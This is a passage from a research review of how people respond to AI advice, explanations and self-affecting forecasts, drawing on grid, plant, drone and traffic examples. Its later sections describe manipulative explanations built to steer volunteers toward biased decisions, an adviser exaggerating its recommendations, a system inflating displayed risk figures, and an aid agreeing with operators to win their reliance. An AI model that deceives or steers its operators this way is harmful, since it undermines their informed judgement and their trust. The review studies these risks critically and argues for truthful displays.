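Asking participants for a first choice may have made them harder to persuade. The longer they spent on that choice, the less likely they were to abandon it. Likewise, an operator who has already run a grid study may respond less to a forecast than one who sees the forecast first.

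An earlier experiment varied what people knew before they received an AI's advice. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, ran two online studies with 90 people each. Participants played a mission commander who decides whether a probe should try to land on Mars. Some first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle of entry, while a control group went straight to the proposed flight path. The AI's assessment of the flight path was always right in the first study and 60% of the time in the second.

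People who saw the background first made better initial and final judgements. They were also better at recognising when the AI was likely to be wrong, and their trust in it matched its reliability more closely. Each study had six versions of the task, which leaves only about 15 people per version. Still, the result suggests that the order of information on a screen affects how people use a recommendation, so a response function measured with one layout might not hold for another.

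### Reasons for the recommendation

Spillner and colleagues also varied whether and how they explained the advice. One group saw no explanation. The others saw which facts about the student had counted for or against graduation, shown as a bar chart, a written text or coloured cells in the data table.

Participants often paid little attention to these explanations, spending less than five seconds on them in 44.8% of cases. To check who was reading, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of them missed it. The AI agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, and participants generally took only about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. They may therefore read explanations mainly when the advice surprises them.

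Even so, the reasons seem to have influenced their choices. When the AI disagreed, the odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. The coloured cells had no clear effect. These estimates are rough, with a confidence interval for the text of 2 to almost 22, and the researchers designed the study to answer other questions. They also tested the text and the bar chart in a second round with a different AI model, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

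The written explanation pushed participants with no experience of AI strongly towards the AI's answer but gave them almost no help in judging whether it was right. Those who read it followed correct advice 76.7% of the time and incorrect advice 73.3% of the time.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether explanations can make decisions worse. They asked 200 online participants whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. All participants received an AI's advice, and 102 of them also saw how much each feature of the car contributed to that advice, as calculated with SHAP. The researchers set the AI to be wrong half the time, and participants never learned how well they were doing.

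A switch is harmful if the participant gives up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, and helpful if the reverse happens. The average participant made about 1.0 harmful switches and 0.6 helpful ones. The advice therefore made people slightly less accurate, which is not surprising because the AI was no more accurate than chance.

Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations have two opposing effects. Participants who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches when the analysis held constant how competent and how responsible for the result they considered the AI. But these participants also considered the AI more competent and more responsible, and each attitude was associated with more harmful switches. In the paper's statistical model, the direct effect of transparency is −0.255 and the effect through the two attitudes is +0.428, for a total of +0.173.

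However, the researchers randomised only the explanations. Participants rated the AI's transparency, competence and responsibility after they had finished, so someone who had followed the AI all along may have rated it highly for that reason. In the randomised comparison, the correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.105, or about 0.3 extra harmful switches per twelve cars. That difference could easily arise by chance among 200 people. The experiment makes it plausible that explanations can do harm, but it is weak evidence that these explanations did.

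The shift of responsibility may also be smaller in a control room, because an operator may have to justify a blackout, while a volunteer loses nothing by mispricing a car.

### Actions and their expected results

The reasons shown in both of these experiments describe the AI's inputs. A display can instead compare the results of each action, as the table in GridOptions does. Researchers were testing such displays in emergency response more than a decade ago. A group at the American research organisation MITRE and Indiana University called the aim of these displays "option awareness". A responder may know exactly where a fire is without knowing whether sending three engines is better than sending five. The group's software simulated many possible futures for each option and showed the spread of results side by side.

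*Operationalizing C2 Agility*, a paper from this line of work, explains that people can then compare options by eye instead of simulating each one in their heads. It reports that such displays improved accuracy, speed and confidence in the group's earlier experiments. Medical Xpress' *Emergency response could be faster, better, and more confident* (2013) describes similar findings from an article by Mark Pfaff and colleagues. In *Sympathetic Decisions*, Drury, Klein and colleagues (2013) tried two of these displays in a week-long simulation that included emergency responders in their real-life roles. The group wanted one of the tools to account for a decision's effects on other people. Pilots seem to want similar information. In a survey reported in *The Effect Of Options On Pilot Decision Making*, they said knowing their options was important in high-risk situations, though a survey doesn't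 show that the information would change what they do.

In the option-awareness work, a choice seems to count as accurate if it is the option that does best across the simulated futures. This tests whether people can read the display, not whether its forecasts come true. Greater confidence helps only if the simulated futures are realistic.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used a setting closer to a working control room. They asked 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering plus some staff who knew the process, to handle three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The participants were split into four equal groups. The first had a basic alarm system, the second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had everything the third had plus an AI adviser. Comparing the third and fourth groups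 therefore shows the adviser's effect.

The adviser detected a fault early and showed the operator its possible consequences and a shortened list of recovery steps. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes such a panel on a simulator of the same kind of plant. The panel shows the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounds, and participants who accept a suggestion must acknowledge it before following the steps.

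In the two simpler faults, both in the methanol tank, participants with the adviser reacted faster and restored the pressure sooner. In the second, they also set the pump more accurately and left the plant in a safer state. The third fault could have overheated the reactor and set off many alarms, and participants had to keep the plant running for 18 minutes. The group with the adviser acknowledged more alarms but had no clear advantage in errors or consequences. Participants made fewer errors in this scenario when the alarms were sorted by priority, a much simpler change than adding the adviser. However, that result is borderline (*p* = 0.034) and could be a chance finding, because the researchers ran about 30 tests for each pair of groups. The evidence that the adviser sped up recovery from the simpler faults is much stronger.

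The adviser also reduced the number of alarms in the two simpler faults. These prevented alarms were small averted events, so in a real plant's log the adviser's warnings could look like mistakes. In the simulator, the researchers knew the warning was right because they had caused the fault themselves. However, they can't tell which part of the adviser helped, because it provided the early warning, the list of consequences and the shorter instructions together.

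Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, built an adviser that compares actions by their expected results. Their 40 participants, mostly technology workers and computer science students with some experience of video games, each supervised six simulated drones searching a town for missing people. One group worked without the adviser and supplied data to train it. The other group flew two 20-minute missions with the adviser and two without, and half of them started with the adviser.

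The program considers actions such as checking a possible sighting, rescuing a stuck drone or changing the search height. It estimates the long-term reward of each, based mainly on finding people and covering ground, and recommends the top three. With this advice, participants found 20% more targets and searched 26.2% more of the area, while reporting about the same workload. The increase in targets found is less certain than the increase in area searched. Its *p*-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test for improvement, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.08.

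The screen layout mattered here too. In a preliminary version, the advice had its own tab, and participants who were busy with drone alerts often missed it. Barr and colleagues then put the advice and the alerts in a single list, in different colours.

The adviser estimated rewards with a model trained on about 1,000 synthetic missions, in which a program imitated people working without advice. On missions left out of training, the average error was 0.55 on a scale from 1 to 22. But the adviser changed how people worked. Participants adjusted the search settings 6.75 times per mission with it and 2.25 times without it, so what followed each action differed somewhat from the training data. The better results suggest that the ranking was still useful, but Barr and colleagues did not check whether the estimates stayed accurate once people followed the advice.

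### How far the results carry

In half of these studies, the person's choice could not change the outcome the system predicted, so the forecast could not affect its own accuracy.

| Study | Participants | Could choices change what the system predicted? | Accuracy checked after people responded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito and Shirado, Study 4 | Online volunteers | Yes, the prediction was about the choice | Yes, over five rounds |
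| Spillner and colleagues | Online volunteers | No, the students' results were already known | Not needed |
| Matschak and colleagues | Online volunteers | No, the cars' prices were already known | Not needed |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Online volunteers | No, the scenarios were fixed | Not needed |
| Amazu and colleagues | Chemical engineering students and staff | Yes | No |
| Barr and colleagues | Technology workers and students | Yes | No, only before use |

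Only one of the six studies checked its prediction's accuracy after people had responded, and it hid the prediction until they had chosen. So none of the six shows whether a forecast stays correct after an operator has read it and acted on it.

The studies fairly consistently find that people move towards a system's advice, often even when it is wrong. The size of the effect is harder to state because the studies measured different things. None of them varied a displayed probability in steps, so they don't show how much more often people would act when shown 60% than when shown 40%. The slope of this response determines where the self-consistent forecast lies and whether retraining will converge.

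Adding a paragraph of explanation could change which forecast is correct, even if the line and the model stayed the same. As a rough calculation, suppose an operator intends to leave the overloaded line alone, and the display advises rerouting. If operators changed their minds as often as the volunteers in the student task (42.9% of the time), the risk of an overload would fall from 60% to about 39%. If they did so as often as the volunteers without AI experience who read a written reason for correct advice (76.7%), it would fall to about 23%. These percentages come from people judging students' records for a small payment, so a grid company should not use them as estimates for its own staff.

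Much less is known about trained operators. The formaldehyde study is the best evidence, but most of its participants were students with relevant training rather than working plant operators. It suggests that advice speeds up the response to simple faults but may do little when many alarms go off at once. The 2013 emergency responders were professionals, but they used the displays in an exercise. Apart from some tests with air traffic controllers, experiments have rarely measured how working operators respond to forecasts.

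Researchers could extend the two simulator studies to check the forecasts too. Barr and colleagues could save the state of a mission each time the adviser makes a recommendation, let the participant continue, and compare the final reward with the estimate for the action taken. Rerunning the mission from the same state with each of the other two actions would test the other two estimates, though a person, or a program that imitates one, would have to fly the rest of each mission.

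## Experiments: models that predict the operator's response

Experiments on advice measure how people respond to displays that already exist. To compare displays before any operator sees them, a designer has to calculate the response in advance. This takes two models, one of what the operator will do after seeing a display and one of what each action leads to. Write *x* for the situation, *d* for the display, *a* for the action and *Y* for the outcome. Then

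P(*Y* | *x*, *d*) = Σ P(*a* | *x*, *d*) × P(*Y* | *x*, *a*)

where the sum runs over all the actions. For each action, the designer multiplies the chance that the operator takes it, given the display, by the chance of the outcome once the operator has taken it, and then adds up the results.

Suppose rerouting prevents an overload on a particular line 90% of the time, and redispatch prevents it 60% of the time. With a plain alarm, 30% of operators reroute and the rest use redispatch, so the expected success rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%. With a new display that lists both success rates, 80% of operators reroute, and the expected success rate rises to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. The entire gain of 15 percentage points comes from the change in operators' choices, since neither remedy has improved.

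The response model can be useful without being exact. The two remedies' success rates differ by 30 percentage points, so if a designer's estimate of the share of operators who reroute is off by ten points, the predicted overall success rate is off by only three. If the remedies worked equally well, the designer could ignore the operators' response when predicting the success rate.

Like action-conditional forecasts, the formula assumes that the display affects the outcome only through the action, so the designer has to list "reroute and watch" and "reroute and relax" separately if the display changes how closely operators watch the line. It also assumes that operators don't act on information missing from *x*. Suppose rerouting always works on 80% of afternoons but only half the time on the other 20%, when unrecorded maintenance interferes. Its average success rate is still 90%. If operators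 know about the maintenance and use redispatch on exactly those afternoons, the real success rate is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 60% = 92%, not the 84% the formula predicts. A designer following the formula would try to persuade everyone to reroute, which would lower the success rate from 92% to 90%.

### Building the response into the forecast

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Log exactly what each operator saw, together with the situation, the operator's response, the action and the outcome.
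2. Vary the display at random, within limits that keep it truthful.
3. Fit the response model, which gives the probability of each action for each situation and display.
4. Fit the outcome model, using a physics simulator where one exists and records where it doesn't.
5. Put a trial forecast on a simulated display, draw actions from the response model, and work out the results with the outcome model.
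6. Replace the trial forecast with the simulated result, and repeat until the two agree.
7. Test both models on operators whose data played no part in the fitting.

To illustrate the loop in steps 5 and 6, suppose the display shows only the overall chance of preventing an overload, and operators reroute less often when that chance looks high. At a displayed 60%, 80% of them reroute, and the share falls steadily to 30% at a displayed 90%. If the designer starts with 69%, the simulation returns 79.5%. Feeding that back in gives about 74%, the next round gives 77%, and the numbers settle at 76%, where 53% of operators reroute. Each round could take a year of observations on a real line, but a computer can run all of them in under a second, which is probably the main practical reason to fit a response model.

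If the display shows a separate forecast for each action, calculating the 90% and the 60% doesn't require such a loop. The designer still needs the response model to compare displays and to predict how many afternoons will end in an overload.

Fitting the two parts separately also takes less data. Designers can base much of a grid's outcome model on physics, and they can fit the response model to pooled data from warnings about many different lines if operators treat those warnings alike. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in the share of operators who reroute from 30% to 80% would take about a dozen trials of each display, while detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600 of each.

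If a designer fits a model to half of each operator's decisions and tests it on the other half, the model may do well by learning those operators' habits and then fail on a new operator. When a control room has only a handful of operators, the designer can leave out one at a time, fit the model to the others, and test it on the decisions of the operator left out.

### What past logs can reveal

A company with years of logs might hope to skip the random variation. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked when this is possible. The quantity they want is

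E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, do(*Ŷ* = *ŷ*)]

which is the average outcome in situation *x* if someone sets the displayed forecast to *ŷ*. The difficulty is that most systems calculate the forecast from the situation by a fixed rule, so the log never contains the same situation with a different forecast. If a certain set of readings always leads to a displayed 60%, and 31% of those afternoons end in an overload, the display may have halved the risk or done nothing. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that even unlimited data of this kind cannot settle the matter without further assumptions.

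The paper describes three solutions. The simplest is to add random noise to the forecast, such as showing 58% or 62% when the model's number is 60%. In simulations that used American census records and an invented effect of the forecast, a small amount of noise was enough to recover the effect from 200,000 examples. Noise of two points is probably smaller than the model's own error, so it would hardly mislead an operator. But in this example, designers would learn only how people respond to forecasts close to 60%.

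A display with distinct categories also helps. If a line turns red above 50%, afternoons at 49% and 51% are nearly the same except for the colour, so a jump in the outcome between them is probably due to the colour. Finally, designers can separate the forecast's effect from the situation's direct effect if the forecasting model is more complicated than the real relationship between situation and outcome, because the forecast then varies in ways that the direct effect cannot match.

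Without randomness, however, we can draw conclusions about all possible forecasts only if the effects of the situation and the forecast add together. They don't in the overload example, because rerouting removes 80% of whatever risk there is, so a warning reduces risk more on a dangerous afternoon. The comparison around 50% would still be sound, but it would not show the effect of a forecast of 20% or 90%.

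When these conditions don't hold, including the forecast in the model can give worse predictions than ignoring the display. In one of the simulations, the forecast was a fixed function of the inputs, and adding the logged forecast as another input made predictions about a new system less accurate. The fitted model had attributed the other inputs' entire effect to the forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend recording every forecast that people see, because the error from ignoring the display grows quickly as new forecasts move away from the old ones. With a linear effect and squared error, doubling the distance quadruples the added error. They also recommend changing the system in small steps, because even a model that includes the forecast becomes less reliable and more dependent on its assumptions as that distance grows.

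### Early models fitted to people's choices

Between 2021 and 2024, several groups fitted models of how people respond to an AI's help. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained a small neural network on the choices of 272 online volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 judgements about either whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. The network's inputs are the details of the case, the AI's recommendation and its explanation, which shows how much each detail contributed. The network also receives each detail multiplied by its contribution, so it can represent a person paying more attention to whatever the explanation highlights. Li and Yin randomly hid or exaggerated some contributions in the explanations that some volunteers saw. This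 is the random variation of step 2, except that Li and Yin did not restrict it to truthful explanations.

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, began instead with how people decide alone. From 53 volunteers who judged without help whether patients had diabetes, they estimated how much weight people give to details such as age and blood glucose. Their framework then treats each form of assistance as a change to those weights:

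- If people see a recommendation at the start, the weights shift towards the AI's answer, or away from it for people who distrust AI. The shift is larger when the AI is more confident.
- If people answer first and then see the recommendation, their answer shows which weights they probably use. Agreement and disagreement with the AI then shift the weights by different amounts.
- If people see only an explanation, the details it highlights count for more and the others for less.

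A third model comes from Heintzman and Williams (2021), in *A Predictive Autonomous Decision Aid for Calibrating Human-Autonomy Reliance*. They designed an aid for an operator who assigns tasks to drones and searchers looking for a lost person. It predicts which task the operator would choose alone, and separately whether the operator will rely on the aid's suggestion. For the choice, a neural network uses the operator's last five choices and a description of the present options. For reliance, the aid assumes that the operator has a running preference *P* for using it, which changes at each step *n*:

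*P*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *P*(*n* − 1) + *s* × *B*(*n*) + noise

Here *B* is the operator's belief in the aid's ability, which rises whenever the aid agrees with the operator. The preference *P* follows that belief at a speed set by *s*, and the operator relies on the aid when *P* reaches a threshold. The aid can't observe *s* or the threshold, so it simulates many possible operators and keeps the settings that best match the real operator's past behaviour.

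| Model | Data | Correct predictions of people's choices | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yin | 272 volunteers, four tasks | 65% to 79%, depending on the task | – |
| Li and colleagues, recommendation at the start | 50 volunteers | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Li and colleagues, recommendation after a first answer | 53 volunteers | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| Li and colleagues, explanation only | 46 volunteers | 71.5% | 72.8% |
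| Heintzman and Williams, choice without the aid | 926 people choosing between gambles | 80% to 83% | – |

A designer needs accurate probabilities to put into the formula, and a high share of correct predictions doesn't guarantee them. If 80% of operators reroute, a model that always predicts rerouting is correct 80% of the time, but putting that prediction into the formula gives a success rate of 90% instead of 84%. Li and colleagues also scored the predicted probabilities. When the recommendation came at the start, their framework typically gave a probability of about 65% to the choice the person made, compared with 59% for the best standard method. When people saw only an explanation, the framework did slightly worse than a standard regression.

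They fitted the framework to half of each volunteer's 30 answers and tested it on the other half, so the test does not show how well it predicts someone whose answers it has not seen. It should need little data on a new person, though, because it starts from what people in general do. Its accuracy fell only slightly when they reduced the training data. Volunteers who scored high on a test of reflective thinking moved further towards a recommendation given at the start than intuitive thinkers did. A single response function for a whole team could hide such differences.

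The evidence for the reliance model is much weaker. The 926 people chose between gambles without any aid, and no real person responded to the aid described here. Heintzman and Williams tested the aid on simulated operators who followed the same kind of equation that it used to predict them. The test shows that the aid can learn the equation's settings if the equation is right, but not that people behave this way.

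In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw advice in several formats from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. The formats changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect advice. A response model with a single rate of following cannot separate these two effects, so it should have one rate for correct advice and another for incorrect advice.

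### Advice that people only partly follow

Once a designer can predict that operators will sometimes ignore advice, the best advice may no longer be the best action. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, write what the person actually does as

θ × advice + (1 − θ) × usual practice

where θ is the share of the time that the person follows the advice. An assistant that expects perfect obedience would prefer the earlier grid remedy with a 3% risk, or 30% if the operator skips the follow-up action, to the one with an 8% risk. But it is the better advice only if operators take the follow-up action more than about 81% of the time.

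Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare departures from advice can lead to results far worse than either the advice or the usual practice would give alone. If the designer accounts for these departures when calculating the advice, the result is never worse than usual practice. In their basic model, the probability θ that the operator follows the advice is constant, but an extension lets it vary with the situation and the action. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) applied trial-and-error learning to the same problem.

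In a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha, merchants overrode an algorithm's recommendations 71% of the time, which lowered profitability by 5.8%. Yet their overrides raised profits for products with growing sales, probably because the merchants knew things that the sales history didn't show. At Alibaba's warehouses, Sun and colleagues used a response model to predict which recommended box sizes packers would probably reject, and changed those recommendations. Rejections fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. However, the packers' choices carried much lower stakes than a grid operator's.

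*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that people who ignore advice return to their usual practice. It uses the full formula, with a separate probability for each action after each recommendation. In the paper's simulation, a car recommends an acceleration to an invented driver who follows the advice 45% of the time. Gentle acceleration is the best action, with a loss of 0.82 if the driver follows the advice. But a driver who ignores this advice usually brakes, so recommending gentle acceleration leads to an expected loss of 1.02. Recommending a steady speed leads to an expected loss of only 0.92, because a driver who ignores that advice usually accelerates. At 80% compliance, the two recommendations are almost equally good.

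In the same example, if the designer knows that drivers comply at least 90% of the time, the best action must also be the best advice, and the designer needs no data on their other responses. Otherwise, the method learns from past responses. The simulated archive held 3.2 million responses for each recommendation, far more than a control room will ever have. Ma and colleagues also assume that people's responses stay the same while the data accumulate.

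Other recent work drops that last assumption. Pulick, Carpenter and Buman (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model patients whose willingness to follow a treatment app depends on its earlier recommendations and on how well they followed them. Planning for this made little difference for some types of patient, but for others it cut a measure of the worst losses to between a half and a third of the next best method's. In *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026), a system decides how serious a worker's condition must be before it recommends a break and how often to recommend one, the same two decisions that an overload display involves. Workers who trust the system more are more likely to comply.

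### Predicting acceptance and assuming it

A forecast can give the chance of success if the operator follows the advice, or the chance of success if the display gives the advice, whether or not the operator follows it. Suppose the display recommends rerouting, and 80% of operators accept while the rest choose redispatch. "If the operator reroutes, the chance of success is 90%" and "If the display recommends rerouting, the chance of success is 84%" are both correct, because the second forecast includes a prediction of how many operators will accept and also counts the outcomes of those who choose redispatch.

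*Human-Oriented World Model* (Hou, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a framework published in November, makes this distinction for AI assistants that support one person over many sessions. In its main example, an assistant suggests a slower exercise to a badminton player, who may accept, change or refuse it. The model can either predict the player's answer as part of its forecast or take that answer as given. If the model is supposed to predict the answer, an evaluator must not give it the answer in advance.

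Confusing the two causes practical errors. An engineer who checks the 90% forecast against every afternoon when the display recommended rerouting will find a success rate of 84% and may wrongly conclude that the forecast was too optimistic. A planner who uses the 90% to decide how many repair crews to keep ready will expect 10 overloads in every 100 cases and get 16.

The forecasts also go out of date for different reasons. If training raises acceptance to 95%, the 84% becomes 88.5% while the 90% stays the same. *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (2026) separates the value of a recommendation policy, including people's overrides, from the value of the treatment itself. A company choosing a display for its current staff needs the value that includes overrides. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) makes a similar correction for hepatitis C treatment by replacing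 the assumption of perfect adherence with each patient's predicted adherence to each treatment.

Hou and colleagues want the log to record the proposal, the person's response, the action taken and the outcome as separate entries. If an operator accepts a plan but carries out a modified version, the outcome is evidence about the modified version. They also insist that predicting someone's acceptance never counts as that person's agreement. The framework is only a proposal, with invented examples and no data.

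For the drone adviser they tested, Barr and colleagues assume that the operator will accept its advice. They estimate the state of the mission after each possible action, allowing for the time the operator would need to carry it out, but otherwise treat the operator's performance as unchanged. This is a reasonable way to rank options, but to predict how a mission will turn out once the operator sees the advice, they would also have to predict which advice the operator takes.

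### When an explanation is worth the delay

Reading an explanation takes time, which an operator may not have. Researchers on self-adaptive systems, meaning software that changes its own configuration while running, for instance during a cyberattack, have included this delay in their models. CPS-VO's *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (2020) lists delayed action and bad human judgement among the possible drawbacks of explaining. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) and *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) treat explaining as a choice that the system has to make. Both use probabilistic model checking, which calculates the chance of each result across the possible paths of a model. According to *Explainable Human-in-the-loop Dynamic Data-Driven Digital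 Twins* (2022), this approach assumes that an explanation makes the operator more likely to succeed but slower to act.

Suppose an operator carries out a remedy correctly 70% of the time without an explanation and 90% of the time after reading one for two minutes. If *t* is the chance that the remedy will still be in time after those two minutes, explaining first succeeds with probability 0.9*t*, which is better than 70% only if *t* is above about 78%. The system should therefore explain first when a line will overload in an hour, but it should probably give the instruction first and explain later when a line may trip within three minutes.

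The calculation's weak point is the assumed improvement from 70% to 90%, because the volunteers in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues often barely looked at explanations. A designer would have to measure the benefit with the company's own operators before trusting the result.

The system can also choose to give no advice, since a correct recommendation that the operator will almost certainly reject may only waste time. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an adviser that estimates how likely a person is to accept a recommendation that contradicts their own choice, given how confident the person and the AI each are. It then gives or withholds the recommendation, whichever has the lower expected loss for the person and the AI together.

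### Explanations chosen for their effect

Li and Yin then used their network to create the explanations people would see. For each case, they set a target answer, started with random numbers in place of an explanation, and adjusted the numbers until the network predicted that people would give that answer. The result had to support the AI's recommendation, but the method never queried the AI model, so the result looked like an explanation without being based on how the AI had reached its recommendation.

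The researchers tested the resulting explanations on newly recruited volunteers. In the helpful version, the target combined the AI's answer with people's independent judgements, a combination that was generally more accurate than either alone. In three of the four tasks, the 276 people who saw these explanations made more accurate decisions than people who saw ordinary ones from SHAP or LIME, a similar method. The exception was spotting toxic text, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

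In the manipulative version, the targets were biased. The income target was "more than $50,000" for every man and "less" for every woman, and the reoffending target was "yes" for every Black defendant and "no" for every white one. The 310 people who saw these explanations made less fair decisions in the income, reoffending and biased-text tasks. Evidence of the same effect for toxic text was weaker. People rated both versions about as transparent and useful as ordinary explanations. Small differences could have gone undetected, but there was no sign that people noticed anything wrong.

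These results are also the best evidence that a rough response model can be useful. Li and Yin correctly predicted only 65% to 79% of choices, but that accuracy was enough to shift a new group's choices in the intended direction.

### Does modelling the response invite steering?

One objection to these models is that a company could use them to control its operators. If a system learned that operators discount every warning by a third, it could show 90% whenever its estimate was 60%. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show why an adviser would exaggerate like this. The adviser in the model wants a person to make a particular decision and can partly predict what that person's own AI assistant will recommend. The adviser does best by recommending an exaggerated version of the decision it wants, which offsets the predictable part of the assistant's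 advice.

Milder steering can look like good design. When the search-and-rescue aid predicts that the operator will ignore its advice, it suggests the task it predicts the operator would choose anyway, even if another task is better. This agreement makes the operator more likely to rely on the aid later. In simulations, average reliance was 3% to 28% higher than with an aid that always suggested the best task. Heintzman and Williams refuse to inflate the ability that the aid reports to the operator, and note that an aid should sometimes reduce reliance. Even so, an operator would be wrong to treat the aid's agreement as a second opinion.

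Every display influences operators' choices, whether or not anyone has modelled its effect. A designer who ignores that effect doesn't know which choices the display encourages. In the overload example, the 60% forecast nearly halved the real risk, although its designer had ignored the operator's response. In Li and Yin's experiment, ordinary explanations led to more mistakes in three tasks than explanations chosen with the reader in mind.

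This reply is a convincing reason to predict the response, but it does not justify showing whatever the prediction favours. A company can use a response model to correct its forecasts and to choose among truthful displays that differ in order, timing or detail, and still forbid changing the numbers or inventing reasons. In the example with two remedies, the formula gives a success rate of 84% for an honest display. Falsely showing redispatch as almost useless might persuade everyone to reroute and raise that rate to 90%. But if the operators who chose redispatch knew about the maintenance, the honest display was already achieving 92%, so the lie would do harm even though the formula shows a gain.

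The log also needs protection. Li and Yin built their network from about 4,000 decisions, without access to the AI that had given the advice, so an outsider who obtained a control room's log could build a similar one. They therefore call for companies to secure such data. The privacy method of Ma and colleagues adds noise to each record, which limits what anyone can learn about a single decision. It does not guarantee the same protection for one operator's many decisions taken together, and it deliberately preserves the overall pattern of responses, which is all a manipulator needs.

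## Simulations: many people acting on the same forecast

A model of a single operator's response can leave out everyone else who sees the display, but a model of how drivers respond to a traffic forecast usually has to include them. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation system used after a concert. If enough of the people leaving take the route with the shortest predicted time, it gets congested and stops being the fastest.

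Suppose 1,000 cars can take either of two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute for every 100 cars on it, and road B takes 15 minutes plus 1 minute for every 100 cars. With 900 cars on A, the trip takes 19 minutes on A and 16 on B, so a single driver who switches to B saves three minutes. But if an app shows these times to everyone and they all take B, the trip takes 25 minutes, while the empty road A would take 10.

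Giving a separate forecast for each action solved this kind of problem for a single reader, but it doesn't when many people act on the same forecast. "If you take B, you will need 16 minutes" is right if one driver acts on it, but nine minutes too low if all 1,000 do. The forecast affects each driver's travel time by influencing the other drivers' choices as well as the driver's own.

The self-consistent forecast is 17.5 minutes on both roads, with 750 cars on A and 250 on B. At that split, no driver can save time by switching.

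### The guidance loop

Engineers have been computing such forecasts for decades. *An Iterative Routing/Assignment Method for Anticipatory Real-Time Route Guidance* (1991) alternates between choosing routes and simulating traffic until the forecast stops changing. Bottom (2000), in *Consistent Anticipatory Route Guidance*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, calls guidance based on self-consistent forecasts "consistent". The procedure is the same kind of loop as for a single operator's display, but with a whole crowd of drivers and a traffic simulator in it:

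1. Guess the travel time on each road for each part of the next hour or so.
2. Turn those times into messages for drivers.
3. Simulate which routes drivers choose after seeing the messages.
4. Simulate the resulting traffic.
5. Compare the simulated travel times with the guess.
6. If they differ, adjust the guess and repeat.

If every simulated driver takes the faster road, completely replacing the old times in step 6 makes all 1,000 cars switch back and forth between the roads forever, as with the operator who had a threshold. Smaller steps help here too. The method of successive averages, a standard choice, moves the estimate halfway towards the first simulated result, a third of the way towards the next, then a quarter, and so on. Starting from 900, the estimated number of cars on A goes to 450, 633, 725, 780, 650, 700, 738, 767 and 690, slowly approaching 750. In Bottom's tests on a small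 simulated network, this method found a consistent forecast in every case with moderate randomness, and a variant that also averages the successive estimates was often two to four times faster.

Broadcasting the travel times that the loop finds may not produce the traffic that would make them correct. A forecast of 17.5 minutes for both roads gives drivers no reason to prefer either. If they split evenly, A takes 15 minutes and B takes 20, so the forecast is wrong. A traffic centre that can send individual messages could make it correct by directing 750 cars to A. With a public broadcast, the correct forecast depends on drivers' habits. If they split evenly when the displayed times are equal, and 50 more choose A for each minute by which it looks faster, the self-consistent forecast is 16.25 minutes for A and 18.75 for B, with 625 cars on A.

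Engineers therefore need a good model of drivers. Bottom assumes that satisfactory models are available and leaves their development to later work. *Consistent* only means that the model's inputs and outputs agree, so consistent guidance can still fail on the road if the model predicts drivers' responses poorly.

The model must also include who sees the message. In an example from Bottom's thesis, 100 cars in each time period travel to the same place by three routes. Routes 1 and 2 share a first stretch and fork at an electronic sign. Normally 25 cars take route 1, 25 take route 2 and 50 take route 3. Then an accident leaves room for only 10 cars per period on route 1. A model in which every driver knows about the accident predicts that 10 cars will take route 1, 30 will take route 2 and 60 will take route 3. By that prediction, 40 cars reach the sign, so the sign should divert 75% of them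 from route 1.

But drivers learn of the accident only at the sign, so 50 cars per period still get that far. Diverting 75% of them sends about 13 towards a gap that fits 10. The extra cars accumulate, and the queue eventually blocks the fork and causes gridlock. Diverting 80% would have kept traffic moving, with a split of 10, 40 and 50 cars.

If very few drivers receive the guidance, the engineer can ignore their reactions because they barely change the traffic. Otherwise, the loop has to run fast enough to be useful. Bottom suggests recalculating the next hour's guidance about every 15 minutes and sending only the messages that apply before the next recalculation. More rounds of the loop make the guidance more consistent but also more out of date when drivers see it. *Development of a Route Guidance Generation System for Real-Time Application*, by Ben-Akiva, Bierlaire and colleagues, describes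 this part of DynaMIT, a system designed for traffic control centres.

### When a slightly late forecast works better

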